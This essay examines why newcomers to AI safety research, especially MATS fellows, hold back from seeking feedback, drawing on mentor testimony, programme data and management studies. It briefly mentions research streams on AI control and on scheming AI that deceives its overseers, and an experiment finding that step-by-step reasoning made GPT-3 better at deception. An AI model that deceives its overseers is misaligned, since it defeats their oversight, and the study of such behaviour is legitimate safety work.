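# Reluctance to seek feedback and share unfinished work among junior AI safety researchers

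## How newcomers to AI safety research are supervised

AI safety research is technical and policy work on preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems. Many people learn it roughly like apprentices, from an experienced researcher (a mentor) who helps them choose a problem, looks at their results and tells them what is wrong. This depends on the mentor seeing the work while it can still change. Mentors complain that newcomers (people in their first year or two of this research) often work alone for too long, hold back early results, avoid asking basic questions and put off writing up their work.

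How much newcomers lose by being reluctant to seek feedback or share unfinished work depends on how much supervision they are offered, which varies greatly between routes into the field.

### The routes in

Fellowships pair newcomers with mentors for several months. Examples include Pivotal, LASR Labs and MATS, which runs in Berkeley and London. Fellows usually work full time, and they meet regularly with their mentors.

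Doctoral students have a supervisor for years. How often they meet depends on the supervisor and the department, and can be weekly or a few times a term. Part-time programmes such as SPAR, which runs remotely, also provide a mentor. They suit people who have a job or a degree to finish, but newcomers have fewer hours to produce anything worth discussing.

The last common route is independent work, often on a grant, where nobody supervises by default. Neel Nanda wrote a guide for people in this position, *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025). Nanda is an interpretability researcher, meaning he studies what happens inside AI models, and has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, according to MATS's *Summer 2026* page. He calls a good mentor "a major accelerator" and tells readers to make finding one a priority. Until they do, he advises them to spend at most a month on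 the basics, then do throwaway projects of one to five days each and spend at least an hour afterwards reviewing what went wrong. He also suggests asking a language model for comments on their understanding, while pretending that someone else wrote the answer, because the model may otherwise flatter them.

One person can pass through several of these routes quickly. MATS followed up with 18 people about five months after its 2024 extension phase and found that a third were doing independent research and roughly a fifth were doing PhDs. In well under a year, some had gone from weekly meetings with a mentor to having no mentor.

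### MATS as an example

MATS is a convenient case to examine closely because it publishes a good deal about how it works. It began in late 2021 and has 631 alumni, according to its announcement for Winter 2027. The Summer 2026 cohort was its largest, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The current cohort lasts ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, and the next will last twelve. MATS is moving to three fellowships a year, starting with the autumn cohort.

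MATS is hard to get into. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), an unsigned MATS analysis of its selection data, reports 2,203 applications for Summer 2026. Of these, 804 reached the stage at which mentors choose among applicants, mentors ranked 189, and 126 applicants received offers. That is 5.7% of everyone who applied and about one in six of those mentors could choose from. So when a fellow doesn't ask for help, a simple lack of ability is probably not the reason, although selection is an imprecise measure of ability. The overview of the same analysis (MATS, 2026) reports that application data could account for between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort.

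Fellows join a "stream", which is one mentor or a few with a shared research agenda. The minimum is an hour a week with the mentor, plus messages on Slack. Against a 40-hour week that is 2.5% of a fellow's working time, and ten to twelve hours over the whole programme. The streams differ in what they add to it:

- At the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit that works on mathematical explanations of neural networks, two or three hours a week with the mentor is not unusual.
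- One biosecurity mentor offers half an hour every Monday and Thursday and answers quick questions within a day, but warns: "I will not debug code."
- A stream on AI control (methods for keeping an untrusted AI system from doing damage) has a weekly hour and welcomes daily updates on Slack, to which the mentor typically replies within two days.
- In the stream on scheming, where fellows study AI systems that deceive their overseers, fellows can book an extra call when they are stuck.
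- Arthur Conmy, who runs an interpretability stream, meets his fellows as a group for an hour a week and fairly often schedules extra meetings himself to see how they are doing.

The last two arrangements are very different for a newcomer who dislikes asking for help, though their descriptions are similar. In the scheming stream the fellow has to initiate contact, whereas in Conmy's stream the mentor often does.

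Fellows also have a research manager, a member of the programme's staff who helps them plan, communicate and get unstuck. Research managers meet weekly with most fellows and most mentors. They track projects' progress and comment on research plans. According to a post for applicants (MATS, 2026), they may also coach fellows on productivity or help them submit a paper. A fellow has at least two people to turn to, though only the mentor is sure to be an expert on the subject.

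Fellows have two milestones: a research plan about halfway through and a symposium presentation at the end. They can then apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, and around 80% of applicants have succeeded in recent cohorts. Because the extension is so much longer than the main phase, MATS estimates that it accounts for about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the programme. Fellows get less supervision during the extension, when MATS expects them to be highly autonomous. In its review of the 2024 extension, MATS found that research managers had become more useful to fellows than in the main phase, largely because mentors were less involved.

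Whether a fellow gets an extension depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the milestones. The mentor, who is best placed to help the fellow, therefore also has a say in whether the fellow stays.

### One project, from question to write-up

Nanda's *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025) divides an empirical project into four stages: ideation (choosing a problem), exploration, understanding (testing hypotheses) and distillation (writing up). He wrote it for interpretability research and presents it as one person's view, based on supervising more than 20 papers. The stages fit a twelve-week fellowship well enough to show where outside feedback could change the result. The project described below uses two of his example questions, but the details of the experiment are illustrative.

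The fellow starts with a broad question, such as what changes inside a language model when its developers train it to hold a conversation. In some streams, choosing a project takes about a week. For the summer cohort, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research and elsewhere pitched projects to one large group of fellows, who tried some out before stating their preferences and starting on an assigned project in week two. A comment at this stage takes little effort and can be very useful. Someone who knows the literature may point out that the question has already been answered, or that it needs more computing power than the fellow will have, when the fellow has only a few days of work to lose.

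Exploration comes next, with the aim of gaining information. The fellow compares the model before and after the training, plots whatever looks odd and follows it up. Nanda suggests making a new plot every few minutes if the experiments are quick, and changing approach after two hours without learning anything. He thinks junior researchers often get stuck here because they believe they are already in the testing stage, and so feel bad for having neither a clear hypothesis nor an obvious next step. If a fellow says "I don't know what I'm doing" in week three, a mentor can answer that this is normal for the stage and suggest five things to plot. A fellow who waits until there is something presentable to show misses this advice. The mentor may also recognise an odd result as a known artefact or as the most interesting thing on the page, when a newcomer often can't tell which it is.

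Suppose that by week seven the fellow has a hypothesis that a chat model stores a summary of the user's message at the special marker where the message ends. To test this, the fellow trains a simple classifier (a "probe") on the model's internal state at the marker, and the probe identifies the topic of the message very well. But every position in this kind of model can draw on everything that came before it, so a probe on the last word of the message, or on the full stop, might do just as well, and then the marker would be nothing special. The fellow needs to run the probe at neighbouring positions, and ideally to overwrite the state at the marker and see whether the model's reply changes. An experienced reader would probably raise this within minutes of seeing the plot, but the fellow, after weeks of work, may not think of it. Untested boring explanations of this kind are among the most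 common reasons Nanda gives for dismissing a paper. In a later post, *My Research Process*, he guesses that at least half of papers are basically useless for lack of scepticism, and remarks that telling people to try harder to be sceptical does not work very well, which suggests that the doubt often has to come from someone else.

Nanda tells his fellows to start the write-up a month before a conference deadline, because people find holes in the argument and notice missing experiments as they write. A reader new to the project will find more. A first draft in week eight leaves time to run a missing experiment, but by week twelve the fellow can only acknowledge the gap or leave it unmentioned.

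The schedule is tighter than the four stages suggest. Nanda says that people often spend more than half of a project working out what is going on and what their plan is. In a twelve-week main phase, that would take more than six weeks. Choosing the problem takes another week and writing takes a month, which leaves about one week for careful testing. In practice the stages overlap, and many fellows finish their papers during the extension. Those who took the 2024 extension generally said that after ten weeks they had only begun to build momentum. Still, a fellow who spends three weeks on a mistake that a mentor would have caught loses a quarter of the main phase.

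### Four behaviours

Some newcomers work alone for too long, letting days or weeks pass without telling anyone who could help. This does the most damage during exploration, when there is no natural point to report progress. Others hide early results. They still attend every meeting, but they show only the plots that worked or describe a result without showing its plot, so the mentor never sees that a probe needed a control. Newcomers may also avoid asking about things they think everyone else knows, such as what a term means, why the group uses one method over another, or whether a number is large. These gaps in understanding can affect a project from the first week. Some newcomers also put off the outline or draft until the experiments are "finished", even though the write-up partly shows which experiments are missing.

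All four are failures of what psychologists and management researchers call feedback-seeking, which means taking the initiative to learn how others judge one's work, either by asking them or by showing it to them. A fellow who receives comments at a compulsory weekly meeting gets feedback without seeking it, which is one reason a programme can address the problem by changing its timetable.

People hold back unfinished work, including ideas, plots, failed runs, outlines and drafts that they do not yet consider presentable. They may be trying to avoid the loss of standing that could come from asking a question or showing weak work. The loss they expect can differ from the loss they actually suffer. For example, a newcomer may dread asking a question that the mentor answers and forgets within a minute.

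Fellows could still reasonably worry that seeking help will make them look dependent. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that the dominant signal in hiring is a reference from someone who has worked directly with the candidate. Some organisations also complained that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. MATS's ratings data weakly support the worry. When mentors score fellows on four qualities, a single overall factor accounts for 60–70% of the variation, which the analysis attributes to a halo effect, where a general impression influences every score. If that is right, doing badly in one respect could lower a fellow's scores in the others. However, the pattern would look much the same if good researchers simply tended to be good at all four.

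### Reluctance and shortage

A newcomer who gets no feedback may be reluctant to ask for help that is available, or may have no one to ask. These cases look alike from outside, since in either one the newcomer might work alone for six weeks and produce a flawed result.

This shortage is probably widespread. The people MATS interviewed described a scarcity of senior researchers who can supervise others as a major bottleneck for technical organisations, even those with money available, because each senior researcher can take on only so many juniors before the quality of supervision drops. MATS presents this as a synthesis of impressions from interviews, and it has some interest in the finding because it trains juniors. However, its admissions figures are consistent with a shortage. More than 2,000 people applied for Summer 2026 and did not get an offer, and some of them will have carried on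 without a mentor. Advising them to share work earlier is not much use unless somebody has agreed to read it.

Offering a newcomer an extra hour with their mentor is a rough test of whether they have too little supervision or are reluctant to use it. The problem was too little supervision if they immediately bring a backlog of questions, and reluctance if they speak in polite generalities and don't mention their broken experiment. Many cases will be mixed. A fellow with one crowded hour a week may save it for the big decisions and drop the small questions, partly to ration the time and partly out of embarrassment. A fellow with a bug in their code whose mentor doesn't debug code lacks one specific kind of help, and may need to ask a peer.

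In the 2024 extension, fellows' feedback showed that research managers were available and approachable, but junior fellows with little experience of working with a manager were unsure what to use them for. This counts as reluctance under the definition above, because the help was there and went partly unused. However, these fellows seem not to have known what they could ask for, and there was no sign that anyone was afraid to ask. As a remedy, MATS proposed a clear overview of what research managers do, and managers who are more directive in offering help.

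## What mentors and newcomers report

Mentors had a broader complaint about MATS fellows well before the 2024 extension. In the winter of 2022–23, a contractor for MATS interviewed seven of its current and former mentors about the summer and autumn cohorts of 2022. The questions included which fellows had seemed most promising, which qualities most fellows lacked, and what would have given the mentors' own fellows more impact.

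### Seven mentors on the 2022 cohorts

The mentors said many fellows lost a lot of time trying to solve problems alone, and many did not know what to do when they got stuck. The fellows they rated most highly read related work, emailed people, looked for Discord servers where people discussed the subject, and asked other fellows or researchers who were in Berkeley. This also saved the mentors time, presumably because they did not have to spend weekly meetings on questions other fellows could answer.

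Mentors said many fellows had little contact with others in their stream or the programme. Some mentors also thought their meetings could have gone better. They wanted fellows to steer the meeting, put the most important points first, and say briefly what they had done and what was blocking them. A mentor may learn little about the project if a fellow spends twenty minutes on a detail of the code, even though the fellow isn't hiding anything.

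The interviewer also talked to junior people about what they thought they were missing. They tended to say that they weren't clever enough, weren't geniuses or didn't have a PhD, whereas the mentors kept returning to motivation, mental health and social skills. The interviewer had been a doctoral student in clinical psychology and wondered whether this background was drawing out the mentors' answers, but the mentors often put these qualities among their top three even when the question was very open. The junior people were not necessarily the fellows whom these mentors had supervised, so the two sets of answers are only loosely comparable.

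Seven mentors is a small number, and the contractor's account doesn't record how many made each point. The question of what most fellows lack also invites a list of faults. Asking for help was part of one item on that list. Perseverance came first, and the mentors also wanted technical skill and a well-developed picture of how AI could go wrong. They disagreed about how to acquire that picture. Some said it comes from talking to people who already have one, and others said it comes from thinking about the problem alone for a long time.

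It is also unclear whether the best fellows did well because they asked for help. Able fellows may find it easier to ask, because they can describe their problem precisely and have less to fear from the answer. Mentors may also think better of the people they hear from, which would be another case of the halo effect that MATS suspects in its ratings.

The remark about peers may be out of date. By the time of the interviews, MATS had added a support team, a community manager, regular networking events and a team of alumni to help current fellows. In a long published account, a fellow from the January to March 2026 cohort describes setting out to meet everyone attending in person and having chatted briefly with nearly all of them by the third week. Casual conversation over dinner then kept the fellow from pursuing two ideas that other people were already working on. The same fellow often felt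 guilty about how much help the operations staff gave, even though the staff had promised to say if the requests became excessive. This is the account of one unusually sociable person, but it suggests that a programme can make peers much easier to reach than the 2022 mentors found them.

### Meetings that nobody booked

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Ethan Perez (2024) writes that "most people under-book ad-hoc meetings." Perez works at Anthropic and also supervises projects outside the company, often with junior researchers. He gives collaborators a link to his calendar and invites them to book a conversation whenever it would help. He promises to tell anyone who books too often, but says this has basically never happened.

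This is better evidence than an impression of someone's character, because a supervisor can see an empty calendar. However, he gives no counts, and "too few" means fewer than he thinks would be useful. His collaborators may have had sensible reasons to hold back. In the same document he warns that he is involved in many projects, sometimes misses Slack messages and can take up to a week to reply. A considerate newcomer could easily conclude that his time is scarce and decide not to book a meeting. His criteria for a strong collaborator also include both asking for help "shamelessly" when work is slow and needing little more than an hour's meeting a week plus messages. A newcomer who wants to meet the second standard has a reason not to book a third meeting in one week, despite the invitation.

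A fellow on Astra, another fellowship, whom Perez supervised, agreed with him. He commented under Perez's post that his collaborators in Astra and MATS "routinely underbook meetings to ask for his support". He had been working with Perez since about the previous October. A fellow may know how stuck his peers are, which a supervisor often doesn't. But he was replying to a post that made the same point, and he was still working under Perez, so his comment isn't independent confirmation.

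Perez also admits that when people don't tell him things, he spends a lot of effort trying to guess whether they are happy and where they are stuck, often without success. All testimony from mentors is limited in this way, because mentors know only who turned up and what those people showed them, and have to infer the rest.

Sometimes the supervisor can't keep up. *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025) is a programme leader's account of a small fellowship in agent foundations, which is mathematical research on what agents are and how they behave. The four fellows did about 1,000 hours of paid work in total. The leader let them choose the projects that interested them most. They chose four separate ones, and the leader could not follow the technical detail of them all. The group met every week, but mostly gave brief reports that were too shallow for the fellows to understand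 one another's work. The leader wishes the fellows had presented their projects to each other a few weeks in.

These fellows don't seem to have been shy. They used the group's Discord server so much that the leader stopped following every conversation, and they arranged their own sessions to read papers and textbooks together. They also published eight posts, half of them explanations of existing ideas, which the leader had encouraged them to write. If they got too little feedback on their research, the way the programme divided up the projects explains it better than reluctance does. Some MATS fellows who "under-used" a mentor may be similar cases, though the mentors interviewed in 2022 were describing fellows who didn't look for help.

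### Newcomers on working alone

People who are not in a fellowship can go much longer without feedback. After the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference announced its acceptances, a facilitator on an introductory course in technical AI safety published a post urging newcomers not to attempt their first paper alone. The facilitator often met people who planned to do so. Some wanted a paper before they applied to any fellowship, and others had been rejected by a selective one such as MATS.

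The argument rests partly on an estimate of the labour in a typical four-author conference paper. Three authors each work 15 to 20 hours a week for about four months, and a senior researcher adds two to five hours a week. One person working full-time would need roughly six months to do it all. A lone author usually gets feedback only by showing a draft to a friend or submitting the paper, while someone on a team with a mentor learns within a week, and often within a day, if an idea is old or won't work. The facilitator suggests that people working alone keep projects to a week or two. These are one person's estimates, but the arithmetic is about right, and most of the accepted papers had at least four authors.

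The facilitator also described people who had won a place on their first fellowship but seriously considered turning it down. They did not yet feel good enough to have a mentor and wanted to improve their skills alone first. This is a much clearer case of reluctance than starting alone after a rejection, since people who do that are not avoiding help.

An exchange from July 2025 shows how hard it can be to distinguish reluctance to seek feedback from a lack of people to ask. It took place during *AMA* (2025), a week in which career advisers from organisations including 80,000 Hours and Probably Good answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. An adviser told an independent researcher that none of the work described was in a form anyone could comment on, and wondered whether the researcher was trying too hard to finish things completely. The researcher replied that there was already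 a paper, along with a draft that invited comments, but had not mentioned the paper or displayed the draft prominently. The researcher had also emailed researchers whose papers had inspired the work, probably without making it clear that the emails were asking for criticism. The researcher added that asking for feedback was exhausting and so happened less often than it should. This person had shared unfinished work and contacted strangers, but had not directly asked somebody with a reason to answer, and an independent researcher has few such people to ask.

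Newcomers who look back on their own projects tend to regret how long they took. In *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* (2025), a software developer who moved into the field in 2022 reports spending 453 hours in 2023 on one project that began at AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme. The team carried on for months after the camp's final presentation and got a paper into a NeurIPS workshop. The author now thinks that they should have published what they had when the camp ended, because the extra months did not improve the results. The author advises others to choose projects of one or two months that senior researchers or the community have approved.

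Spread over 10 to 12 months, 453 hours is about ten hours a week, or eleven weeks of full-time work, so the project was slow mainly in calendar time. The author blames an over-ambitious plan with too many questions and doesn't mention being afraid to show the work, which the team had already presented. The argument also benefits from hindsight, because the same decision would have looked like persistence if the extra months had produced a striking result. The author also argues for speed by citing a winning entry for a bounty run by the UK's AI Security Institute. The entry took a few hours to propose and about three weeks to build. The author rates that outcome above taking part in MATS or in ARENA, a training programme, both of which took much more time. But a competition in which a few entrants take most of the rewards is a poor guide to how a typical short project turns out.

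Other newcomers used the help available to them early. *My reflections on doing a research fellowship* describes how a Pivotal fellow with a legal background worked with a research manager in the weeks between the offer and the start of the programme to settle on a direction and think about who would make a good mentor. Mentors listing what most fellows lack would not mention people like this.

### Too few people to ask

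The main rival explanation is shortage, and a survey of people in Australia and New Zealand who worked in AI safety or wanted to offers some numbers on it. Its organiser first held 35 interviews of about an hour each, drew up a list of 15 barriers from them, and then had 37 people rate each barrier from 0 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). Seventeen of the 37 already worked in the field. The averages for the barriers closest to the question were:

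| Barrier | All respondents | Technical (21 people) | Governance and policy (13 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of mentorship | 3.03 | 3.30 | 2.62 |
| Lack of strong local networks | 2.33 | 2.15 | 2.54 |
| Lack of quality feedback | 2.08 | 2.50 | 1.23 |
| Lack of collaborators | 2.06 | 2.10 | 1.69 |

Lack of mentorship ranked second of the 15 obstacles, just behind the lack of well-paid local jobs (3.11), and first among technical people. Lack of quality feedback ranked eleventh overall and last among governance people. On a separate frequency scale, 14 of the 36 people who answered reported often or always feeling lonely or disconnected while pursuing this career, and half reported often or always feeling things like self-doubt and fear of failure.

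The ratings favour shortage, at least for technical work in a region far from the main centres, but they are not strong evidence. The organiser says they are neither a social scientist nor a statistician, and with 13 governance respondents, one person could shift an average by up to 0.4. More importantly, none of the 15 barriers described the respondent's own reluctance, so nobody could report it. Someone who had asked five researchers for comments and heard nothing could give the same rating for feedback as someone who had never asked. The overall score for feedback may also be low because many respondents were still trying to enter the field and perhaps had little work to comment on.

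Programme figures also suggest that mentors are hard to find. In MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort of 63 fellows and 20 mentors, 24% of fellows said that without the programme they might have researched alignment independently, with no mentor, though they could choose more than one option. A mentor had thought each of these fellows worth supervising. SPAR, the part-time programme that the course facilitator recommends as the default, accepts about 20% of people who apply to between three and five of its projects.

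MATS's interviews with employers and funders in late 2025 help explain why the shortage lasts. Because senior researchers have so little time to supervise, organisations hire people who need hardly any supervision, usually experienced ones. Newcomers therefore have fewer junior jobs in which to learn to work more independently. Senior time is not the only constraint, since some large organisations had room for more people but could not hire them because of internal headcount limits. The interviewees knew how many juniors they could take, but not how many of those juniors would ask for help.

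Mentor time can be scarce even inside a programme. *Advice for budding research managers/coaches after 6 months*, by a research manager at MATS, gives the default as 30 minutes a week with the mentor, spent entirely on what the fellow has done and will do next. That is half the one-hour minimum MATS has since advertised. Part of the research manager's job is to help fellows use this time well, but having only half an hour makes them even more likely to drop small questions.

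Going a long time without feedback may also make people reluctant to seek it. In *My first year in AI alignment*, a newcomer reports getting "virtually no feedback" on whether the research was going well, and not knowing how to get any even in principle. The writer took the lack of praise and other positive signals as weak evidence of doing badly. Someone who believes that for a year could well find it harder to approach a mentor when one becomes available, although the writer doesn't describe that happening. If it does happen, asking newcomers why they didn't seek help at a given moment would miss part of the cause.

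Shortage doesn't explain every case, however. Perez's collaborators had access to an open calendar, the people who considered declining a fellowship had already been offered a place, and the 2022 fellows were surrounded by other fellows. Reluctance better explains cases where help is close and free, while shortage better explains those where a newcomer is outside a programme or far from other researchers.

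### How well each behaviour is attested

The best-supported claim is that newcomers work alone for too long. The 2022 mentors, Perez, his fellow and the course facilitator all describe it, and they saw different people in different settings. None of them gives a rate, and the seven mentors' "many fellows" could mean a third of the fellows or nearly all. Those mentors were also describing people selected for MATS, who may be more independent, or more anxious to appear so, than others who want to enter the field.

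None of this testimony compares newcomers in AI safety with newcomers in other fields. A reader of the 2022 interviews remarked that the skills the mentors found missing, such as knowing when to ask for help and how to run a meeting with a supervisor, sounded like the main things people learn during a PhD in AI, though the reader admitted to not doing one. If that is right, the mentors may largely have been describing beginners in research generally, and supervisors in other sciences would probably have similar complaints. The testimony therefore can't show that AI safety has a special problem.

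There is moderate evidence that newcomers put off writing up their work. The former software developer and the adviser who expressed doubts in July 2025 both describe people who held on to a project for too long, and some mentors say the same about papers. But the habit isn't confined to newcomers. When one interpretability team explained why it was publishing short, unpolished experiments, it said that many researchers it had spoken to had useful results they hadn't published. Another researcher replied enthusiastically but admitted to having set a lower bar for posting and then mostly procrastinated anyway.

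Newcomers who seem to keep their results to themselves may have been asked not to publish them. *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* (2024) describes two MATS fellows who tested whether asking GPT-3 to reason step by step made it better at deception. They found that it did and wrote up the result in a day or two, but their mentor asked them not to publish, fearing it would help others make models more capable. The author disagreed about the danger but accepted the decision, and later found that it had somewhat dampened their initiative.

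The evidence that newcomers avoid basic questions is limited. The 2022 mentors spoke about asking for help in general, which includes help with debugging as well as questions about what a term means. The most vivid description is in *Let's talk about Impostor syndrome in AI safety*, by a psychotherapist who works with people in the field. It describes Ezra, a fellow at a governance organisation who has many questions about Chinese AI regulation but fears that his supervisor will think him underqualified if he asks them. He searches online instead and works 80 hours a week. Ezra is an illustrative example who may well resemble the therapist's clients, but people who see a therapist about anxiety are not a representative sample of newcomers, and the therapist doesn't estimate how common his behaviour is.

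Hiding early results is the least well attested of the four, and testimony is a poor way to detect it. Mentors can't report results they were never shown, and newcomers have little reason to admit publicly that they held some back. Those who publish accounts of their first year are probably among the least reluctant to share. The 2022 mentors' wish for clearer summaries could reflect concealment, but inexperience would explain it just as well. Ezra corrects his slides until the last moment, which is polishing rather than concealment. Research managers are better placed to notice concealment because they speak to fellows between meetings with the mentor, but the MATS research manager's advice is about getting more out of those meetings and doesn't mention withheld results.

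## Why newcomers hold back from asking

Even when help is nearby and free, a newcomer still has to decide to ask for it. Management researchers have studied this decision for about forty years, mostly among office workers. Most of them still use the account in *Feedback as an individual resource* (Ashford and Cummings, 1983), which treats feedback as something employees can seek out themselves, though doing so has drawbacks.

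### Gain, effort and standing

In this account, people ask when they expect the benefit of an answer, to their work or their peace of mind, to outweigh the effort of getting it and the risk to their standing. Whitaker (2007) describes effort as the amount of work employees feel they must put in to get feedback. For a newcomer, this could mean finding time in the mentor's week and reducing a messy problem to something the mentor can grasp in five minutes. Asking puts a person's standing at risk because it shows that they need the information, which others may take as a sign of weakness or uncertainty.

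In *Reflections on the looking glass*, Ashford, Blatt and VandeWalle reviewed two decades of research on feedback-seeking and distinguished the wish to protect one's image from the wish to protect one's ego. Bad news about a project hurts even if nobody else hears it, so a fellow may avoid their mentor's assessment without worrying about getting a good reference.

Employees can also watch for feedback instead of asking. A newcomer might study the mentor's face when a plot goes up on the screen, or compare their slides with another fellow's. Watching doesn't expose the newcomer, but it leaves them to guess what the mentor thinks.

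Suppose a fellow could work something out alone in three hours, or save 170 minutes by spending ten writing to their mentor for the answer. If the fellow thinks there is a 5% chance that asking will damage the mentor's opinion of them, holding back makes sense only if that damage would be as bad as losing about 57 hours of work. Damaging a casual acquaintance's opinion would not be that bad, but damaging a mentor's could be if it helps determine whether the fellow gets another six months in the field. These numbers are made up, and whether holding back makes sense depends heavily on whether the real risk is nearer 5% or 0.1%.

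### What surveys of employees found

*How are we doing after 30 years?* (Anseel, Beatty and colleagues, 2015) combines the results of 69 papers on feedback-seeking at work. It reports correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

People who saw more drawbacks to seeking feedback asked for it less (a correlation of −0.25, from eight studies). They didn't watch for it any less (−0.01), which fits the idea that the drawbacks come from being seen to ask. People who valued feedback more also asked for it more (0.29). Both correlations with asking are modest, each accounting for less than a tenth of the variation in how much people ask. Employees who got on better with their supervisor also asked more, and this correlation was stronger (0.43), although it comes from only three studies and 440 people.

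Employees who were unsure what their job required sought no more feedback than anyone else (0.00, from nine studies), and those who scored higher on a broader measure of uncertainty sought slightly less (−0.12, from three). If this carries over to fellowships, mentors who wait for confused fellows to come forward will often not hear from them.

On average, criticism doesn't seem to discourage employees from seeking feedback. Those who received more negative feedback also sought more of it, with a correlation of 0.26 in the paper's main table. (The text gives 0.46, which is the figure from a single study of asking for feedback.) This is hard to interpret, because people who ask more will also hear more criticism.

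Younger and newer employees sought feedback more than experienced ones, though the differences were small. Newcomers could ask more than their seniors and still ask too little, as the mentors complain. The pattern may also depend on whom they ask. *Feedback Seeking Following Career Transitions* (Callister and Kramer, 1999) followed employees who had transferred to new posts, surveying them three times over a year. These employees gradually asked their peers less but kept asking their supervisors about as much.

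Anseel and colleagues found almost no relationship between feedback-seeking and job performance (0.07, from 11 studies), which weakens the case for urging newcomers to ask. The figure for asking alone was 0.13, from four studies. They also cite a 1996 study in which newcomers who sought feedback did no better in performance or satisfaction than those who didn't. Asking might still help, because struggling people may ask more, which would hide the benefit. It's also possible that feedback isn't very useful in many jobs.

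I would not put much weight on this result for research fellowships, where one missing control can invalidate a whole project. A fellowship is somewhere between a job and a course, and the meta-analysis left out studies in educational settings and studies of advice-seeking and help-seeking more generally. Correlations also cannot show what would happen if a programme got its fellows to ask more.

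### Asking in front of a judge

Experiments can separate the fear of looking bad from other differences between people. Ashford and Northcraft (1992), in *Conveying More (or Less) Than We Realize*, asked 67 psychology undergraduates to act as managers. Each had half an hour to respond to ten office memos on a computer. After each memo, they could request a free paragraph on the merits of the possible responses.

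Some students worked alone in a cubicle. Others sat between two observers, with their screen projected on the wall behind them, so that the observers could see every request for feedback but not the feedback itself. The researchers told some of these students that the observers were there to work out what kind of person they were, and told the rest that the observers weren't evaluating them. Before starting, some students also learned how often the previous participant had supposedly asked. The average number of requests, out of ten, was:

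| What students heard about the previous participant | Alone | Observers "not evaluating" | Observers evaluating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked once | 3.75 | 2.80 | 1.50 |
| Nothing | 7.60 | 5.20 | 3.95 |
| Asked nine times | 7.88 | 6.40 | 5.51 |

Students asked for information 6.5 times on average when alone, 4.8 times in front of observers who weren't evaluating them, and 3.8 times in front of observers who were. So they gave up free information because someone would see them ask for it. Students with observers were also more nervous about asking. When the researchers controlled for this nervousness and for anxiety about the task, the effect of the setting shrank by about a third and was no longer statistically significant. Students with observers were no more anxious about the task itself, which makes it less likely that they just wanted to finish and leave.

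Hearing that other people asked a lot made students ask more, but they still asked less in front of an evaluator than in private. Telling students that nobody was judging them also had a limited effect; 46% of that group still reported that the observers were evaluating their performance. Junior researchers may similarly doubt a mentor who promises that no question is stupid.

Each cell of the table covers only about seven students, so the individual figures are rough. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, students managed a portfolio of shares alongside other participants, and having an audience reduced asking only marginally. The researchers attributed this to a weak set-up, which may be right, but they reached that explanation after seeing the result.

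The students in this experiment got their feedback from a computer while strangers looked on, whereas a fellow has to ask the person judging them. I expect that to strengthen the effect, though fellows also get to know their mentors over months, which could weaken it.

### Whether asking really costs standing

In a second study, Ashford and Northcraft examined whether the students' fear was accurate by asking what observers think of people who seek feedback. They sent a short story to 480 non-academic managers at a small college, and 312 replied. In the story, a colleague called Bob comes to the reader's office the day after giving a presentation. In some versions he asks for feedback on the presentation, and in others he asks for a copy of an article. The researchers also varied whether Bob was the reader's boss, peer or subordinate, whether he was new, and whether his past performance was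 "superior" or "only average".

Asking for feedback improved the managers' opinion of a superior performer. Their rating of his ability and potential rose from 3.80 to 4.18, and their rating of personal qualities such as confidence and likability rose from 5.24 to 5.71. Asking did not help an average performer, whose ratings fell from 2.96 to 2.93 for ability and potential and from 4.28 to 4.16 for personal qualities.

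Being new made no significant difference to how managers judged an employee's request for feedback, although the researchers had expected people to excuse a newcomer's uncertainty. Managers rated the employee's potential about 1.1 points higher when his record was superior rather than average, which was roughly three times the most that asking for feedback ever added.

These managers were reacting to a paragraph about an imaginary man who asks for feedback once, on a presentation he has already finished. A fellow who brings the mentor a plot that may be wrong is showing weak work as well as asking about it. The researchers wondered whether the fifth or tenth request would make the same impression as the first, and thought that asking could look like extreme weakness if the answer was already obvious to everyone. They found some evidence that frequent asking can make a good impression in an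 unpublished 1989 experiment, in which people playing supervisors watched a subordinate ask for feedback and judged frequent askers more concerned and interested.

In a better-known paper, *Smart People Ask for (My) Advice*, Brooks, Gino and Schweitzer (2015) concluded that the fear of looking incompetent is misplaced. They ran five experiments with some 1,500 participants, according to Government Executive (2015). In one, which Florida Tech's *Seek Advice!* summarises, 170 people each solved a brainteaser and believed they had an anonymous partner in the room. The partner was a computer program that sent half the participants the message "I hope it went well" and the other half the same message with a request for advice. Participants who received the request rated the partner as more competent and were more willing to ask the partner for advice on a similar task.

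The researchers think people are flattered to be asked for advice. According to Scientific American's *Asking Advice Makes a Good Impression*, being asked makes people feel more confident, and they then think better of whoever asked. But Government Executive reports that people thought less of someone who asked them about a subject they knew nothing about. In an interview with Entrepreneur, Brooks said that asking helps most when the task is hard and the adviser feels like an expert. Asking about easy things didn't lower people's opinion of the asker.

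A fellowship is close to the ideal case in that the mentor is an expert and research is hard, but it differs from the study in other ways. The participants knew almost nothing else about their partner, so one friendly message could easily sway them, while a mentor has weeks of other evidence. The partner also asked for advice before showing any work. And I doubt that mentors stay flattered when every new fellow asks them the same question about array shapes.

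In June 2023 Harvard placed Francesca Gino, one of the advice paper's three researchers, on administrative leave and asked journals to retract four of her other papers over concerns about data tampering. Gino has denied wrongdoing and sued the university. Six of her co-authors, including Schweitzer, set up Many Co-Authors to collect information on where the data for all her joint papers came from, but nobody has vetted the co-authors' answers. Until an independent team repeats the advice paper's experiments, I'd treat them as weaker support than their fame suggests. The 1992 vignette study points in a similar direction for strong performers and doesn't depend on Gino's work.

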